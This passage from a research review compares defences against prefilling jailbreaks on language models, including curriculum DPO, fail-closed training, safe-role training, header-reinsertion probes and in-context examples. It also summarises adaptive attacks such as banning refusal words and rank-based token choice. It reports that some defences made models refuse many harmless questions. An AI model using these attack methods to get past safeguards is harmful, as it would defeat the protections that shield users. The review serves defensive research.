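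The side effects are hard to judge from this study. Zhao and colleagues report that the original Llama model refused 40.9% of XSTest questions and the W-DOOR model 44.0%, and they treat these as needless refusals. Yet Coalson and Hong found that Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the harmless questions they tried. The full XSTest set contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones. If the reported rates cover both kinds, a model that refused every unsafe question and no harmless ones would have a refusal rate of 44%, and the small differences between methods would not show whether refusals had become better or worse.

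### Can a model resist forced openings without practising on them?

Three methods from 2026 improve resistance to prefilling without training on any harmful openings. Such methods would be useful if developers can't predict what an attacker will write.

**Curriculum training.** Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed the order of the examples. Their results on token suppression, described earlier, showed that this lowers the probability of harmful tokens deep into an answer. To rank the examples, they had the untrained model answer each request and compared its answer ŷ with the safe answer y⁺ and the unsafe one y⁻:

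m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the texts. A high m means the model already leans towards the safe answer, so the example is easy. Training runs through three groups of examples, from easy to hard. Within each group, the share of examples available after t of T steps is roughly √(t/T), so about half are available after a quarter of the steps. Between groups, the partly trained model becomes the new reference for DPO.

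The researchers tested the parts separately by forcing the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer:

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| Gradually widening pool only | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| New reference between stages only | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Widening pool and new references | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

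The analysis by Zhao and colleagues suggests why new references help. Resetting the reference returns w to 1/2, so a DPO run that had nearly stopped learning starts learning again. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and unsafe answers jump after each reset.

Needless refusals on XSTest stayed at about 1% or less, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. But these models began with their safeguards removed, so the results don't show how much the method would add to a model that already has good safety tuning. The judge's input included the forced opening as well as the continuation, which may have raised all the rates.

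Much of Kumar and colleagues' work was cleaning the data, and they kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs of answers from two popular safety datasets. In one, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the less harmful of two answers. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had marked them down for being unhelpful. Training on such pairs would often teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

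**Fail-closed training.** Coalson and Hong borrowed an idea from engineering, where a fail-closed system blocks access when one of its parts breaks. Because removing one refusal direction can stop a chat model from refusing, they tried to give the model spare ones:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with all the directions found earlier, from the activations at every layer and token. If the columns of Q span those directions, each activation h becomes h − QQᵀh.
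3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests in this condition. On harmless requests, with nothing removed, keep its predictions close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once led to harmful answers on only 1% of requests. The figure was 97% when each training round had removed only the newest direction, so cumulative removal during training is what creates working backup directions. The protection is still incomplete, because finding and removing a new direction in the finished model led to harmful answers on 17.0% of requests, compared with 93.0% before the training.

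The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 1.6% for six prompt attacks across five models. Prefilling with 5 to 25 forced tokens succeeded more often, though its average rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% on both Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, but still 83.5% to 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Without Llama-3-8B, the average would be about 6%.

Llama-3-8B had also been the most robust of the five against prompt attacks, at 0.5%. The contrast may arise because every refusal in the training data starts at the first token. The model learns several ways to reach a refusal there, and a forced opening skips that point. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may still need explicit training on forced openings.

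**Safe-role training.** In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models a character who would not want to help with harm. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, invented a kind and honest character, then answered about 600 questions on personality and values in that role. It also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as whether to join a gathering of new neighbours. The researchers added 240 refusals written in the character's voice and fine-tuned six models on the combined data. For comparison, they trained the same models on a dataset of about the same length, made up of ordinary conversations and 240 ordinary refusals.

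The test forced one fixed, agreeable sentence. Average attack success rates over three sets of requests were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary safety data | Safe-role data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untuned | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B, untuned | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat-tuned | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
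| Qwen3-4B, chat-tuned | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The method greatly improved the untuned models. Of the two chat-tuned models, which are closer to what developers would want to protect, it made one worse and left the other about the same. Pang and colleagues suggest that the role conflicts with behaviour a chat model has already learned.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the character. A smaller dataset, without the everyday situations, gave lower prefilling rates on four of the six models, including 4.4% on Gemma-2-2B. But that version of Gemma fully answered only 9.6% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 42.0% after training on the full dataset. Refusals made up a larger share of the smaller dataset, so some of the apparent robustness was probably a general reluctance to answer. Even with the full dataset, the models fully answered only 36% to 66% of the harmless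 questions.

### Reinserting the start of the model's turn

Any-Depth Alignment does not change the model's weights. It relies on the assistant header, the control tokens that mark where the model's answer begins, because safety tuning has taught the model to refuse just after them. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting these tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse at that point. In effect, this returns the model to the position where its refusals are strongest, with the harmful text now in its context.

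The simpler version works like this:

1. The model writes normally, and every 100 tokens or so the software makes a temporary copy of the answer so far.
2. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer and returns the refusal.
4. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues.

The second version adds the header but generates no text after it. A linear probe, trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, uses the activations at the header to determine whether to stop. The probe was over 99.5% accurate on its validation data. Probes that used activations at the last ordinary token did clearly worse.

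For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and forced long stretches of its answers on other models. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 forced tokens, averaged over four sets of requests:

| Defence | Stopped or refused | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | – |
| Recovery training | 55.6% | – |
| Header, then a short continuation | 87.2% | 6.2% |
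| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 97.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate safety model | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| Header and probe | 99.9% | 0.4% |

(The last column counts false alarms by the check, so refusals that Gemma makes by itself are extra. The paper measures recovery training differently, as a change in the model's own refusals.)

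The probe remained effective at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and across models from several developers. The version that relies on the model writing a refusal depended more on how the model was tuned. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 forced tokens, from under 25% after only 100 without it. It was less effective on a distilled DeepSeek model, where the probe still detected nearly all harmful content. That fits the evidence that a model can detect harm without refusing.

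Zhang and colleagues call this the model's innate safety. The test is fairly easy for any detector, however, because the answer already contains several hundred tokens of openly harmful text, and Granite Guardian did almost as well as the probe. The probe's clearest advantages are its few false alarms and its speed. It reuses computations the model has already made, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is. A separate safety model needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer.

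Fine-tuning also weakened the probe less than it weakened trained refusals, because the probe is separate from the model's choice of words. After 1,000 fine-tuning steps on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped over 99% of answers with 100 forced tokens. However, the user may see some harmful text before the next check.

### Why examples in the prompt gave limited protection

A cheaper idea is to put examples of good behaviour in the prompt and let the model imitate them. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, compared two kinds on nine open-weight models. In the first, the example answers were plain refusals. In the second, they began by agreeing and then turned to a refusal with a word such as "however". With six forced tokens, and a language model as judge, some of the success rates were:

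| Model and requests | No examples | Plain refusals | Agreement, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, SORRY-Bench | 68.2% | 67.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SORRY-Bench | 42.0% | 51.6% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | 74.7% | 78.0% | 71.6% |

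Like ordinary safety tuning, plain refusals never show what to do after an agreeable start. Increasing their number from 2 to 16 made little difference. Examples of the second kind do show this, and they worked well on most models with AdvBench, but much less well with the more varied requests of SORRY-Bench. Xue and colleagues suspect that the examples help mainly when they resemble the request.

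The protection also weakened when the attacker added a prompt jailbreak. On another set of requests, the success rate against Vicuna-7B rose from 10% with prefilling alone to between 72% and 78% with the combined attacks. The examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests, regardless of size. This may be because ordinary helpful answers also start agreeably, so a model that copies the pattern will switch to a refusal after those openings too.

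Describing good behaviour in the prompt seems to have similar limits. When Pang and colleagues put their safe character in LRC-4B's prompt instead of training the model on it, prefilling succeeded on 16.7% of requests, compared with 5.0% after training.

### What if the attacker controls the decoding software?

Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip the header checks, the examples and a defence such as J-Anchor, which also intervenes while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method for services where the provider runs the software.

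On such a service, the probe can still be useful if the provider blocks prefilling, as Anthropic now does for its newer models, because prompt jailbreaks also produce harmful text partway through an answer. Against four prompt attacks on Gemma-2-9B, the probe cut the success rate from over 50% to 2%. Banning refusal words through the provider's interface shouldn't defeat the probe, since it reads activations and doesn't generate text. The version that depends on a written refusal would be vulnerable if the ban also applied to the temporary copy.

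The effects of training stay with the weights when a model is shared, but anyone who has the weights can train them again. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often less so than the original. Fail-closed training makes it harder to bypass refusals by removing a refusal direction, but it doesn't prevent retraining. For open-weight models, these methods make attacks require more effort but can't guarantee a refusal.

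### How far can the results be compared?

The methods can't be ranked on their published prefilling rates, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects those rates:

| Method | Models before the defence | Forced opening | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Chat-tuned | 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer | Large losses on three of five models in a later test |
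| DOOR and W-DOOR | Chat-tuned | 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer | Unclear |
| Curriculum training | Safeguards removed | 20 tokens of a harmful answer | About 1% refused or less |
| Fail-closed training | Chat-tuned | 5 to 25 tokens of agreement | 46% to 96% answered |
| Safe-role training | Mostly untuned | One agreeable sentence | 36% to 66% fully answered |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Mostly chat-tuned | Up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer | 0.4% flagged on Gemma-2-9B |
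| Examples in the prompt | Mixed | 6 tokens | Many refused on most models |

The figures in the last column were measured no more uniformly than those in the others, even though most come from XSTest. Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest questions in their training data and tested on the other 50, which should make their models look better on it. They also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, while Pang and colleagues required a complete answer.

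Some researchers let the attacker adapt, but only through the prompt. Coalson and Hong ran three automated attacks from scratch against every defended model, including the recovery-trained ones. Kumar and colleagues did the same with three attacks on 40 requests. On Yi-1.5-9B, an adaptive suffix search succeeded 38.3% of the time after standard DPO and 5.8% after curriculum training, so curriculum training also helped against an attack that adapted to the model. Pang and colleagues used fixed jailbreak templates, as did Xue and colleagues.

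The prefilling tests all used openings written in advance, without regard to the defence. Most were plain agreement or the start of a harmful answer, whereas Struppek and colleagues had their best results with imitation system messages and openings tailored to one model. Forcing attacks designed for a particular defence have usually worked much better than the standard test. Recovery training failed on most requests when Rachidy and colleagues also banned refusal words. Choosing harmful tokens by rank defeated it too, so Vega and Singh proposed matching ranks. The A2D defence for diffusion models stopped ordinary prefilling but not Singh's tampering with half-written answers.
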